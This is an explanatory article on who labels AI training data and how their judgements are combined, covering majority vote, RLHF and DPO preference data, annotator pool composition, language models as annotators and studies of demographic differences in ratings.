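# Who labels AI training data, and how their judgements are combined

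## How people's judgements become labels

Many AI systems learn from examples that people have judged. Someone looks at a photograph and records that it shows a horse, or reads a comment and records that it is abusive. Developers use these records to train a model, adjusting it until its outputs match them, and later to test it on examples it has not seen. Each thing a person judges, such as a comment, an image or a chatbot's answer, is an *item*, and the value recorded for it is a *label*. The person is an *annotator*, also called a rater or labeller, though a language model is now sometimes used instead. All the annotators who labelled a dataset form its *annotator pool*.

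*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling as a kind of measurement. A label, like an answer in a survey, is an imperfect measurement of something that nobody observes directly. Labels for toxicity or helpfulness can't be checked against a better instrument, as a thermometer can, because these qualities are *subjective constructs*. They exist only as people perceive them, and people often perceive the same item differently.

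### From a comment to a classifier

Suppose three of five annotators judge the comment "Only an idiot could have written this article" to be toxic, and two do not. The dataset needs one value per comment, so its makers use *aggregation*, which is any rule that turns several judgements into one label or score. The usual rule is majority vote, which gives each item the label that most of its annotators chose, so this comment is recorded as "toxic". A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, then trains on thousands of comments labelled this way. Its developers test it on labelled comments they held back from training, counting how often it reproduces the recorded label. If this comment is among them and the classifier labels it harmless, they count an error, even though two of the five annotators also judged it not toxic.

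*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes a search for personal attacks among 63 million comments from English Wikipedia's discussion pages. That was far too many for people to read, so the researchers paid workers on the platform Crowdflower to judge 115,737 of them and used the judgements to build a classifier. At least ten workers judged each comment. Workers had to pass ten test questions before they could start, and those who scored below 70% on such questions lost access to the task. The researchers had tried several wordings of the main question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. By majority vote, 11.7% of the judged comments were attacks. The researchers used three fifths of the data for training, a fifth for tuning and a fifth for testing. The classifier did about as well as the pooled judgement of three workers.

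Wulczyn and colleagues also kept the fraction of workers who saw an attack in each comment, which majority vote discards. If seven of ten workers see an attack, the label can be "attack" or 0.7. Under majority vote, a comment gets the same label whether six or all ten workers see an attack. A classifier trained on majority labels estimates the chance that most annotators would call a comment an attack, while one trained on fractions estimates the fraction who would.

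Outsiders who use a dataset often cannot make this choice. According to *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021), most datasets include only the combined label. Some give the share of annotators behind each label. Fewer contain *disaggregated data*, which lists each annotator's own judgement under an anonymous identifier, and a few of these add the annotators' backgrounds. Without disaggregated data, nobody can tell whether the same people are repeatedly outvoted.

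Labels of this sort can affect work far removed from the people who gave them. *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (2017) describes a companion set of 159,686 Wikipedia comments, labelled for toxicity in the same way. Jigsaw, the Google unit where Thain and Dixon worked, later offered Perspective API, a public service that scores comments for toxicity. Other researchers used its scores to label new data, filter training text and grade language models. The service will stay active until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

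### Where majority vote came from

Before the 1990s, domain experts did most of the annotation for language software, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025). Everybody assumed that the tasks, such as recognising names in a text, had a single correct solution, and disagreement counted as error. Statisticians had a more refined method by 1979, when Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate the true labels and each annotator's reliability together.

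Crowdsourcing, which means paying large numbers of strangers online to do small tasks, then made labels cheap. In 2007 the makers of ImageNet, a collection of pictures for training image recognition, moved their labelling to the marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, where more than 49,000 workers labelled 3.2 million images. Because workers make mistakes, dataset makers collected several judgements per item to improve the final label, a practice that Prabhakaran and colleagues trace to work by Snow and others in 2008. Makers of large datasets mostly settled on majority vote, while makers of smaller ones sometimes let an expert, often one of the study's own authors, decide the disputed cases. Both methods assume that one correct label exists and that the majority or the expert will probably find it. That assumption is sensible for labelling pictures of horses, but it is much less clear that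 it holds for hate speech and toxicity, where the same procedure was later used.

### From two answers to a chatbot

Chatbot developers ask annotators to compare answers, because few people can say how helpful an answer is on an absolute scale. An annotator reads a request, such as one for an explanation of inflation that a child could follow, and two answers from a model, then picks the better answer. The request, the preferred answer and the rejected answer make one entry of *preference data*. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Annotators can often say how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but in much of the published work developers reduce this to "A" or "B" before training.

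*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used people's rankings to train InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each request. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so the method produces comparisons quickly. OpenAI collected rankings for about 33,000 requests and used them to train a *reward model*, which predicts which answer people prefer. Given a request and an answer, the reward model returns a single number. Training widens the gap between the numbers for the preferred and the rejected answer. Under an assumption called the Bradley–Terry model, the size of that gap gives the predicted odds that a person would choose one over the other. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the language model is trained to produce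 answers that score highly, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the final step of RLHF and worked out what the best possible language model would look like for any given reward. In that model the following relation holds for every answer, where β is a constant that sets the strength of the penalty for straying:

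reward = β × log (probability of the answer now ÷ its probability in the starting model) + a term that depends only on the request

The last term is the same for two answers to the same request, so it cancels out in a comparison. The result depends only on the language model's own probabilities. Developers can therefore train the model directly on the preference data, raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The adjustment is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

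Judgements may become labels without any vote. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were judged by only one contractor each because of cost, although contractors who saw the same pair agreed only about 73% of the time. The judgements are instead combined during training, when one reward model is fitted to all the contractors' choices and reaches some compromise where they conflict. DPO also combines judgements during training. Xu and colleagues note that major public preference datasets have either one annotator per comparison or a single merged label, so later users can't see where annotators disagreed.

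By 2026 preference data was one of several kinds of feedback used in training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes training on answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and code, and on feedback from AI systems instead of people. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preferences and rubrics (written lists of criteria) as the two dominant kinds of feedback for tasks without checkable answers. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of their preference data still comes from people. Lambert reports that these companies continue to treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

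### What a label can aim at

Whether three votes out of five got the comment right depends on what the label is for. Whether a comment containing the word "recieve" has a spelling error is a fact that a dictionary can settle, whatever the annotators say. If three of five annotators overlook the error, the majority has made a mistake rather than expressed a different opinion. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends a direct check by program or one careful annotator for features of this kind, and several annotators for subjective features such as harmfulness or tone.

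No dictionary can settle whether a comment is toxic. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) defines subjectivity as the existence of several valid ground truths. A toxicity label can still have a definite target, which is the average perception in a population, such as the users of a forum. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) formally defines a group's perspective on an item as the expected judgement of a member drawn at random. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, this is the share of members who would say yes. The five annotators are then a small opinion poll. Three of them voted yes, which puts the share at 60%, with a standard error of about 22 percentage points even if they are a random sample of the users. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) write in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that representing a population properly takes dozens if not hundreds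 of annotators for each item.

For some items the relevant population is a particular group. Members of a group that a slur targets may use the word among themselves with affection or pride, and *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) observes that the speaker's identity often decides whether a use is harmful. A platform that wants to protect these people without deleting their own conversations has good reason to ask them and not the general public. For chatbots, Ouyang and colleagues suggested that where a text disproportionately affects a minority, the preferences of annotators from that minority might deserve more weight. The Specialized Rater Pools dataset, described in *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023), lets its users choose the group, because three groups of annotators judged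 the same 25,500 comments, with five people from each group per comment.

Members of an affected group may disagree about how to judge a post. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators judge posts that contained slurs against their own communities, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.06 and 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Only six to nine people judged each slur, and the researchers found them through professional networks in AI, so the results are a poor guide to the communities at large, but they do show that a group's perception, too, can be an average over people who disagree.

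Instructions can also change what annotators are judging. Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into groups of 20 and gave each group the same 200 Twitter posts. Annotators who were asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful agreed very little (0.20 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure with the same end points as alpha). Those who were asked whether it met the criteria for hate speech, and were given detailed guidelines, reached 0.78. A control group given the same question but only a short definition scored 0.15. The guidelines had turned a question about perception into something close to a question of fact. A company that enforces a content policy wants this kind of agreement, but it only measures how consistently annotators apply the policy, and doesn't measure whether they or anyone else find the posts hateful.

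### Random error and shared bias

Once the target is fixed, ratings can deviate from it through random error or shared bias. Suppose a dataset's makers want to know how toxic a forum's users would rate a comment on average, and the true answer is 6 out of 10. They hire five annotators from a country where the comment's main insult is unfamiliar, who rate it 3, 5, 4, 2 and 6, an average of 4. The scatter around 4 is *random error*, which differs from annotator to annotator and tends to affect the average less as more people answer. Some of it may be honest difference of opinion rather than carelessness, but it cancels out in the same way. The gap between 4 and 6 is *shared bias*, a deviation that many annotators have in the same direction. Another 500 annotators from that country would make the average of 4 more certain but bring it no nearer to 6. If the makers had wanted to know how people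 in that country perceive the comment, 4 would have been correct and there would have been no bias.

Chew and colleagues divide the deviations by source. In their examples, an annotator who lacks medical knowledge marks a true claim about vitamin D as false twice, which shows a stable tendency. The same annotator marks a true claim about Venus correctly once and wrongly once, which is a passing lapse. A third source is the difficulty of the item. Passing lapses average out over many annotators, but stable tendencies do so only if the pool also includes people who lean the other way. An item that misleads everybody produces shared bias however large the pool is.

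They then applied the scheme to 500 items on which four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another. When error meant departing from the consensus, error rates varied far more between items than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the log-odds scale). When error meant giving a label that the annotator personally rejected two months later, they varied far more between annotators (1.19, against 0.05 for items). Four annotators are too few to estimate the 1.19 precisely. Even so, the main source of error in the same judgements shifted from difficult items to individual annotators when the definition of error changed.

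Whoever builds a dataset therefore has to decide whom to ask, how to ask them, and how to combine their answers. The choice of people determines whose perception the labels can represent and which biases the annotators share. The form of the question matters because a yes-or-no vote cannot distinguish a real difference in perception from a difference in *personal threshold*. The two annotators who voted against "toxic" may have seen as much hostility in the comment as the other three, but need more of it before they use the word. In a *pairwise comparison*, the annotator says which of two comments is more toxic. In principle the threshold then plays no part, which is the main reason to expect less error and bias from comparisons than from votes.

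## Who is in an annotator pool

Calling a dataset's annotators "diverse" may mean that there are many of them, that they come from many countries, or that they resemble the people who will use the system. A pool can have one of these properties without the others. The word sometimes also refers to annotators' expertise in the subject or their personal stake in what they are judging.

### Five properties of a pool

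Suppose a local newspaper wants to label the comments under its articles on disability benefits. It defines its target as how toxic its readers, on average, find each comment. It could hire any of these pools:

| Pool | Number | Variety | Match to readers | Expertise | Personal stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 first-year students at one university | High | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| 20 people from 20 countries | Low | High | Low | Low | Low |
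| 100 readers drawn at random | Medium | Same as the readership | High | Low | A few people |
| 3 lawyers who specialise in hate speech | Low | Low | Low | High | Low |
| 15 local people who receive the benefits | Low | Medium | Low | From experience | High |

The students would give a precise estimate of the wrong thing, because having many of them does not reduce the biases they share as young people at one university. The people from 20 countries probably have different biases, some of which may cancel out, but there is no reason to expect their average to match that of the newspaper's readers. Only the random sample of readers estimates the stated target. The lawyers are the best judges of whether a comment breaks the law. If the newspaper decided that the people under discussion should have the final say, it would need the benefit recipients, since its random sample would contain too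 few of them.

Professional knowledge and personal experience can lead to different judgements. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, reports that academic and clinical experts often overestimate how well people with intellectual disabilities understand simplified texts. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), another survey of the field, cites a 2019 study in which community members labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. People with personal experience are not always right, but if a label is meant to record whether certain readers can understand a text, those readers are the obvious people to ask.

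Dataset makers can partly correct a poor match afterwards. Xu and colleagues recommend that builders of preference data borrow from survey research: define the target population, set quotas for its groups, record annotators' backgrounds, and weight the answers. If half the newspaper's readers are over 50 but only 20 of 100 annotators are, each older annotator's answer counts 2.5 times and each younger one's 0.625 times. This restores the age balance but increases random error. If answers vary equally within both age groups, the 100 weighted annotators are about as informative as 64 unweighted ones. Weighting can't correct for a group missing from the pool or a characteristic nobody recorded.

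Each item may also get only a few annotators, even when the pool is large. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) analysed judgements by 971 annotators, but only about six judged each text. If a group makes up a tenth of a pool and each item goes to six annotators at random, 53% of the items will have no annotator from that group. The labels on those items won't reflect the group's perception, however varied the pool is.

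### Real pools and what developers disclose

EXIST 2024, a collection of English and Spanish Twitter posts labelled for sexism, is one of the few public datasets that report who their annotators were. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset had 725 annotators from 45 countries, with six people judging each post. Of the annotators who judged Spanish posts, 64% came from Spanish-speaking countries, but only 24% of those who judged English posts came from English-speaking ones. The others may have read English fluently and still missed an insult that is familiar in Manchester or Atlanta.

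Researchers may also exclude small groups after the labelling. Mohammadi and colleagues left categories with less than 2% of the annotators out of their statistical analysis, which removed 69 people, including all three in the "Middle Eastern" category. Three people are too few to support an estimate for a group, so the exclusion is reasonable, but the results then cover a narrower set of people than the dataset. Munir and colleagues, citing *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024), report that 42% of experiments exclude minorities in this way. That paper concerns research on fairness rather than annotation projects, so the figure may not hold for annotation.

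*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) used fewer annotators but had more of them judge each item. It studied how people would advise someone in a dilemma, such as whether to save for retirement or take a year off to travel. For each of 2,262 scenarios, ten annotators chose the better of two actions, and 550 annotators made about 23,000 choices in total. Men and women contributed almost equally. People aged 35 to 44 made 38% of the choices, and those under 35 made only 16%. Americans made 55%, people from England 39%, and everyone else 7%. The pool is large and has a fair spread of ages, but it is a poor guide to opinion outside the United States and England.

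Taubenfeld and colleagues found that the demographic groups were about equally inclined to choose, for example, the more empathetic action. Americans, people from England and the rest each chose it 42% of the time. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because each figure is an average over many scenarios, and two groups could have the same average while choosing the empathetic action in different scenarios.

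Much less information is public about who provides the preference data behind commercial chatbots. About 40 contractors ranked answers for InstructGPT, a very small group for a model meant for the general public. Academic researchers have since collected preference data that records more about the people who gave it. The PRISM dataset, which Kirk and others published in 2024, contains individual people's feedback on language models. Mohammadi and colleagues cite it as evidence that ratings of an answer's helpfulness or creativity vary with cultural background, age, gender and personal values.

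In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) used the same ten questions to review the public documents for six series of models from five leading developers: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. One question was how the company hired, selected and prepared its annotators. He found that most developers describe the annotation task, for instance whether people compared two answers or edited one, but say little about how they chose and trained the annotators or how the annotators' backgrounds might affect the data. Xu and colleagues cite the audit for a stronger claim, that the developers of major models "virtually stopped reporting" these details after 2022.

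The audit runs up to GPT-5, released in August 2025, and covers what companies publish, which may differ from what they know or do. A company could have a carefully balanced pool and not disclose it for commercial reasons. Chalkidis notes that developers increasingly use model-generated data in place of human judgements, so newer documents may also have fewer annotators to describe. Either way, outsiders can't check whether the people behind a model's preference data match any population, and they can't correct for a mismatch by weighting.

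### How working conditions produce agreement

How a company recruits affects who can take part. Munir and colleagues report that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, which is unsuitable for most annotation tasks. Screening narrows the pool further. Removing workers who fail test questions, as the Wikipedia project did, is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, but if the test comments are open to interpretation, it also removes attentive people who disagree with whoever wrote the answer key. The remaining annotators will agree more with one another, partly because the company selected them for agreement.

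Pay gives annotators a reason to agree even after they have passed the screening. If a client can reject work and refuse to pay for it, the safest answer is the one the client seems to want. Suppose four of ten workers find a comment toxic and six do not. All ten suspect that the client wants a strict standard, and four of the six switch their answer to "toxic" to protect their pay. Eight workers now label the comment toxic, so the majority label flips and the share of pairs of workers who agree rises from 47% to 64%, although nobody perceives the comment differently. Anyone who treats agreement as a sign of quality would prefer the second set of labels.

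Munir and colleagues call this *performative alignment*. They write that the threat of non-payment leads workers in poorer countries to suppress their own cultural views and guess what the client wants. They cite three papers from 2022: Miceli and Posada's *The Data-Production Dispositif*, a paper by Varanasi and others on low-income women's experiences of crowd work, and *Whose AI Dream?* by Wang and others. The review is better evidence that this pressure exists than of how large it is, because it does not estimate how many labels change as a result. The effect is probably much smaller when workers label pictures of horses than when they label insults.

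Munir and colleagues also claim in their review that volunteers are often more accurate than paid workers on specialised material, because they care about the subject. Judging by their titles, two of the three papers cited for this are on other subjects, one on computer systems that hold conversations about images and one on uncertainty in discriminatory algorithms. The third, a 2025 paper by Wallace and others, is on paid and unpaid contributors. Munir and colleagues also cite it for the finding that people with direct experience of a subject did better than paid workers. Volunteers with such experience differ from ordinary crowd workers in knowledge as well as pay, so their greater accuracy does not show that payment makes people careless.

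Poor working conditions can also reduce agreement. Xu and Jurgens list fatigue, the order of the items and a tendency to settle for any acceptable answer as causes of inconsistent labels, and they note that some workers choose whatever maximises their pay. They also cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and others in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Low agreement may therefore come from fatigue as well as differences of opinion, while cautious workers may give the same answer even if they perceive the items differently. The labels alone don't show which explanation is right, but asking some of the same people again, with their payment guaranteed, would help.

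Annotators increasingly check labels proposed by a model instead of labelling items from scratch. Munir and colleagues report that people tend to confirm a plausible suggestion rather than do the extra work of disagreeing, an effect known as anchoring. Two annotators who accept the same suggestion have not judged the item independently, and if the model is biased, the pool may come to share its bias.

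### Language models as annotators

Models also label data with no human check, because they are fast and cheap. On subjective questions, it matters whose judgements the model reproduces. A developer might try to choose by telling the model to answer as a woman, for example, or as a Black annotator with a college degree. This would be a very cheap way to include a group's views if the answers resembled those of real members.

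Occhipinti and colleagues tested this with 23 openly available models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated how intimate Twitter posts were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite workplace emails were, each on a five-point scale. For each text the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each of the five answers. They compared this distribution with the answers of real annotators from a given group, using a similarity score:

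similarity = 1 − (average number of steps the answers must move to turn one distribution into the other ÷ 4)

One comment shows why the similarity score is not just a comparison of averages. Four men rated the comment's offensiveness 2, 2, 3 and 3, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, but turning one set of ratings into the other means moving each rating by an average of one step, so the similarity is 0.75. A model could match the average exactly without reflecting that one woman found the comment very offensive and two found nothing wrong with it.

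When the models had no instruction about identity, their answers were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators, and about equally close to men's and women's. Eleven of the models were *base models*, which have only learned to continue text, and twelve were *instruction-tuned*, which means they were further trained to follow requests. The average gap between the models' similarity to White annotators and their similarity to Black annotators was 0.089 for the base models and 0.047 for the instruction-tuned ones. A gap of 0.047 is equivalent to moving about a fifth of the answers by one step. This difference is small for a single text, but it tends in the same direction over thousands of texts, so it acts as a shared bias.

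Naming a group in the prompt helped ten of the eleven base models. Among the instruction-tuned models, the kind people normally use, it helped five, made no difference to two and hurt five. The near-zero average combined opposite effects on different groups. On offensiveness, telling these models to answer as a Black annotator lowered their similarity to real Black annotators by 0.074, compared with a prompt that didn't mention identity. Similarity fell by 0.035 for women and for Asian annotators, and by 0.087 for Black women. On politeness, it did not fall for any minority group.

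The changes in the average rating suggest what went wrong. The first column below gives the difference between each group's offensiveness ratings and the average across all annotators, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second gives the change in the instruction-tuned models' ratings when the prompt named that group.

| Group | Real difference | Change in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
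| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

These women rated offensiveness almost exactly as everybody did, so a model that imitated them accurately would hardly have changed its ratings. Instead, the models rated as if women were noticeably easier to offend. For Black annotators, the models' ratings moved in the right direction but exaggerated the difference by about half. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the prompt brings out a stereotype of the group. The prompts did bring the politeness ratings closer to people's, mainly because the models had rated the emails as less polite than people did, and naming almost any group raised the ratings.

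Larger models matched human annotators better overall but were no better at adopting a group's view. This may not hold for the strongest commercial models, which are far more capable than those in the study. The data also came from a single collection of English texts. Each text had about six judgements, so a group's "distribution" for one text often comes from only two or three people. Averages over many texts are therefore much more reliable than a comparison on any single text.

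Mohammadi and colleagues had earlier tried a similar method on the EXIST posts, with two OpenAI models and two Llama models. They gave the models profiles that combined gender, age, ethnicity, education and region. GPT-4o's accuracy went from 76% to 75% in English and from 75% to 77% in Spanish. The larger Llama model's accuracy fell from 66% to 64% in English and from 64% to 58% in Spanish. These figures are poor evidence of whether the profiles worked, because the models were scored against the majority label of all the annotators. A model that imitated a dissenting group perfectly would have lost accuracy on this test. Occhipinti and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing each profile with the real members of its group.

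*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) studies the labels that models give but no human annotator does. The researchers had four small models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, judge texts from four content-moderation datasets. The larger models were more confident when they gave a label that no human annotator had chosen. The researchers then summarised each model by its confidence in these cases, and each person by how far their labels departed from the model's predictions, which let them rank the annotators of one dataset by their resemblance to the model. If background made no difference, a quarter of every group would be in the quarter of annotators most similar to the model.

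For summaries based on the other three datasets, the share was lowest among men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa, at about 21 to 22%, and highest among women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, at 28 to 29%. The pattern was the same for all four models. Lai and colleagues interpret it as a sign of bias in the models' training text, and note that the African men were the largest group in the pool, with 169 members.

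The evidence for this is weak. Among 169 people, the difference between 21.5% and 25% is six men, which chance alone would often produce. The agreement between models adds little, since every comparison used the same 169 men. When the researchers based the summaries on the dataset these men had labelled, the order of the groups changed from model to model, and the men came last for only two of the four. The number of African men in the pool also could not have affected how closely the models resembled them, because the models had not been trained on these annotators' labels.

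Models also give much less varied answers than people. Taubenfeld and colleagues put their dilemmas to 25 models, 20 times each, and told them to recommend exactly one of the two actions. Where the human annotators split about evenly, a model gave the same recommendation more than 91% of the time on average. Using different models added only a little variety: among ten models from different series, average agreement never fell below 83%. The models were giving advice rather than labelling data, and they might have hedged if they had not been told to choose one action. But if they behave similarly as annotators, a panel of ten models will often agree almost unanimously on an item that splits people evenly.

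## How far judgements differ between groups

The claim that older people find online comments more offensive than younger people do could mean that older annotators give higher offensiveness ratings on average. It could also mean that an annotator's age helps predict how that person will rate a given comment, or that the age groups agree about most comments and differ only over a few kinds, such as those with swearing. These claims need different evidence. A real difference in averages can be nearly useless for predicting one person's rating. Studies of annotators seem to contradict one another partly because they tested different claims.

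### Average ratings

Later papers often cite two studies for the claim that groups differ on average. One is *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), in which 641 Americans rated the same 15 social media posts. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing. On the hostile posts, Black annotators' offensiveness ratings averaged 3.85 out of 5 and White annotators' averaged 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. Women's ratings were 0.32 standard deviations above men's. On the posts in African American English, Black and White annotators' ratings did not differ detectably. There were only five posts of each kind, so other posts might have given different gaps.

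In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) used far more texts. Their dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 judgements by 1,484 people, sampled to match the US population by sex, age and race. For the part on offensiveness, 262 people each rated about 50 Reddit comments on a five-point scale, so each of the 1,500 comments received 8.7 ratings on average. Pei and Jurgens favoured borderline comments, where they expected an annotator's background to matter most. After allowing for how offensive each comment was, they found that Black annotators rated comments 0.29 points higher than White annotators, and that people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points higher than those aged 18 to 25. Men and women did not differ. In a separate task with 506 annotators, college graduates rated emails 0.15 points less polite than people with only a high school education.

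Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with the scores in Ruddit, the older dataset that supplied the comments. White annotators' average ratings correlated with those scores at 0.66, and Black and Asian annotators' averages at about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens suggested that Ruddit might largely reflect White annotators' views. However, most of this gap could come from the sizes of the groups. In a pool that mirrors the US population, a comment with nine ratings has about six from White annotators and one from a Black annotator, and an average of six ratings is much less noisy than a single rating. Given the low agreement in POPQUORN (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29), single ratings would correlate with Ruddit at about 0.42 even if Black and White annotators perceived every comment alike.

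### Counting people instead of ratings

A few unusually harsh annotators can also make a whole group look harsh. If POPQUORN's 262 annotators matched the population, about 35 of them were Black. Suppose five of those 35 rated everything harshly. Their 250 ratings would make the average for Black annotators harsher, though in another sample the harsh annotators might have belonged to a different group. Pei and Jurgens's regression had a term for each comment but none for each annotator, so it would have treated the 250 ratings as independent evidence about Black annotators, even though they came from only five people.

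Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, repeated the regression and then added a term for each annotator to account for how strict that person generally is. The table shows some of the differences they estimated, in points on the five-point scale, with standard errors in brackets.

| Comparison | Terms for comments only | Terms for comments and annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian | +0.18 (0.04) | +0.19 (0.16) |
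| White and Asian | −0.11 (0.04) | −0.10 (0.13) |
| Hispanic and Asian | −0.41 (0.08) | −0.40 (0.28) |
| Non-binary people and men | −0.23 (0.06) | −0.23 (0.21) |
| Aged 60–64 and over 65 | +0.20 (0.05) | +0.19 (0.18) |

The estimated differences hardly changed, but the standard errors became about 3.6 times as large. By the usual test, a difference has to be at least about twice its standard error to count as more than chance. All the differences in the first column of results pass this test, but none in the second column do.

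The size of the increase shows how much individual strictness matters. When each person gives *m* ratings, leaving out the annotator term makes the squared standard error too small by a factor of about

1 + (*m* − 1) × *s*

where *s* is the share of the remaining variation that comes from people's stable leanings. With 50 ratings each and a factor of 3.6² ≈ 13, *s* is about 0.24. Roughly a quarter of the variation left after allowing for the comment therefore comes from some people being generally stricter than others. For comparing groups, the 13,036 ratings are worth only about 1,000 ratings from 1,000 different people.

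The new estimate for Black and Asian annotators is compatible with a difference anywhere from −0.13 to +0.50 points, so it does not show that the groups perceive comments alike. Having each person rate more comments would barely narrow that range, because 50 ratings are already enough to estimate how strict someone is. A study with POPQUORN's mix of people would need about 1,500 annotators to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.19 points.

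The table also omits the comparison between Black and White annotators. Their gap is still 0.29 points with the annotator terms included, and it is based on more people than the comparisons with Asian annotators, of whom there were probably only about 20. The other standard errors suggest a standard error of roughly 0.11 for this gap, so it would probably still be statistically significant. But it is one of many comparisons that someone could have picked out after seeing the results.

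Maurer and colleagues' main analysis was stricter. They estimated hundreds of effects at once in four datasets of harmful language, covering annotators' traits, the wording of the texts and combinations of the two. Their method pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero. In POPQUORN and in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, where they had 1,385 annotators, no annotator trait kept an effect of its own. This is good evidence against large differences between groups across all comments, but much weaker evidence against small ones, because the method tends to remove them.

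Larger pools do reveal small differences. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) analysed eight datasets about harmful or unsafe content, one of them with 4,300 annotators. Their models also included terms for annotators and items, but they tested age, gender and ethnicity together instead of testing each trait against hundreds of other effects. Adding these demographics improved the fit in six of the eight datasets. Adding annotators' world region, defined by the values people there report in surveys, also improved the fit in six, even after accounting for demographics.

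Yet demographics accounted for only about 5% of the variation *between annotators* on average, and region also accounted for about 5%. If differences between annotators make up a quarter of all the variation in ratings of the same item, as in POPQUORN, then demographics and region each account for little more than 1% of the total.

### Predicting one person's judgement

Such a small share helps little in predicting how a particular person will judge a comment. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this by training a language model, Llama 3 8B, on 147,297 judgements by 2,614 Americans. The judgements came from five tasks: rating intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. Some versions of the model were given only the text. Others were also given the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or an identifying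 number for the annotator, or both. Unlike a model that is only told to answer as a woman, these models could learn from real women's answers.

Demographics improved the predictions on new texts when the model had seen the annotators in training. Each annotator's identifying number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the number brought no further gain. Neither made a noticeable difference for annotators the model had not seen.

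Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model had used demographics to recognise individuals. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, her profile identifies her. To test this, they compared annotators with unique profiles to those with common ones. The gains were largest for people with unique profiles, and there was no consistent gain for the others, so the model had learned how individuals rate but very little about how groups do.

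Demographic information can sometimes help a model predict the judgements of annotators it was not trained on. In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) split the Measuring Hate Speech corpus into training and test data in 1,400 random ways, with no annotator in both sets. Demographics helped most when annotators had mostly agreed about the training comments but often disagreed about the test comments. Models were scored by how often they ranked a positive case above a negative one, so guessing would score 50%. In one favourable split, adding annotators' real profiles raised the score by only 1.3 points, from 64.7% to 66.0%. Shuffling the profiles among annotators gave 64.5%, which shows that the model had learned something real about groups. In an unfavourable split, real profiles made no difference.

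Comparing pairs of annotators directly, without a model, gives a similar result. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, examined POPQUORN and two other datasets, D3CODE and DICES. Two annotators from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%. Any single trait explained at most 6.2% of the variation in judgements of the same item in D3CODE, which covers many countries, compared with at most 2.6% in POPQUORN and 1.7% in DICES.

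### How a weak predictor can shift a dataset

The composition of a pool can matter even when group membership explains as little of the variation as these percentages indicate. Suppose two groups of equal size rate the toxicity of a comment, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1. Group A's average is 0.1 above the midpoint between the groups and group B's is 0.1 below it, so the groups differ by 0.2 standard deviations. The variance between the groups is 0.1² = 0.01, compared with 1 within them, so membership explains about 1% of the total. If one member of each group rates the comment, the member of group A gives the higher rating only 56% of the time.

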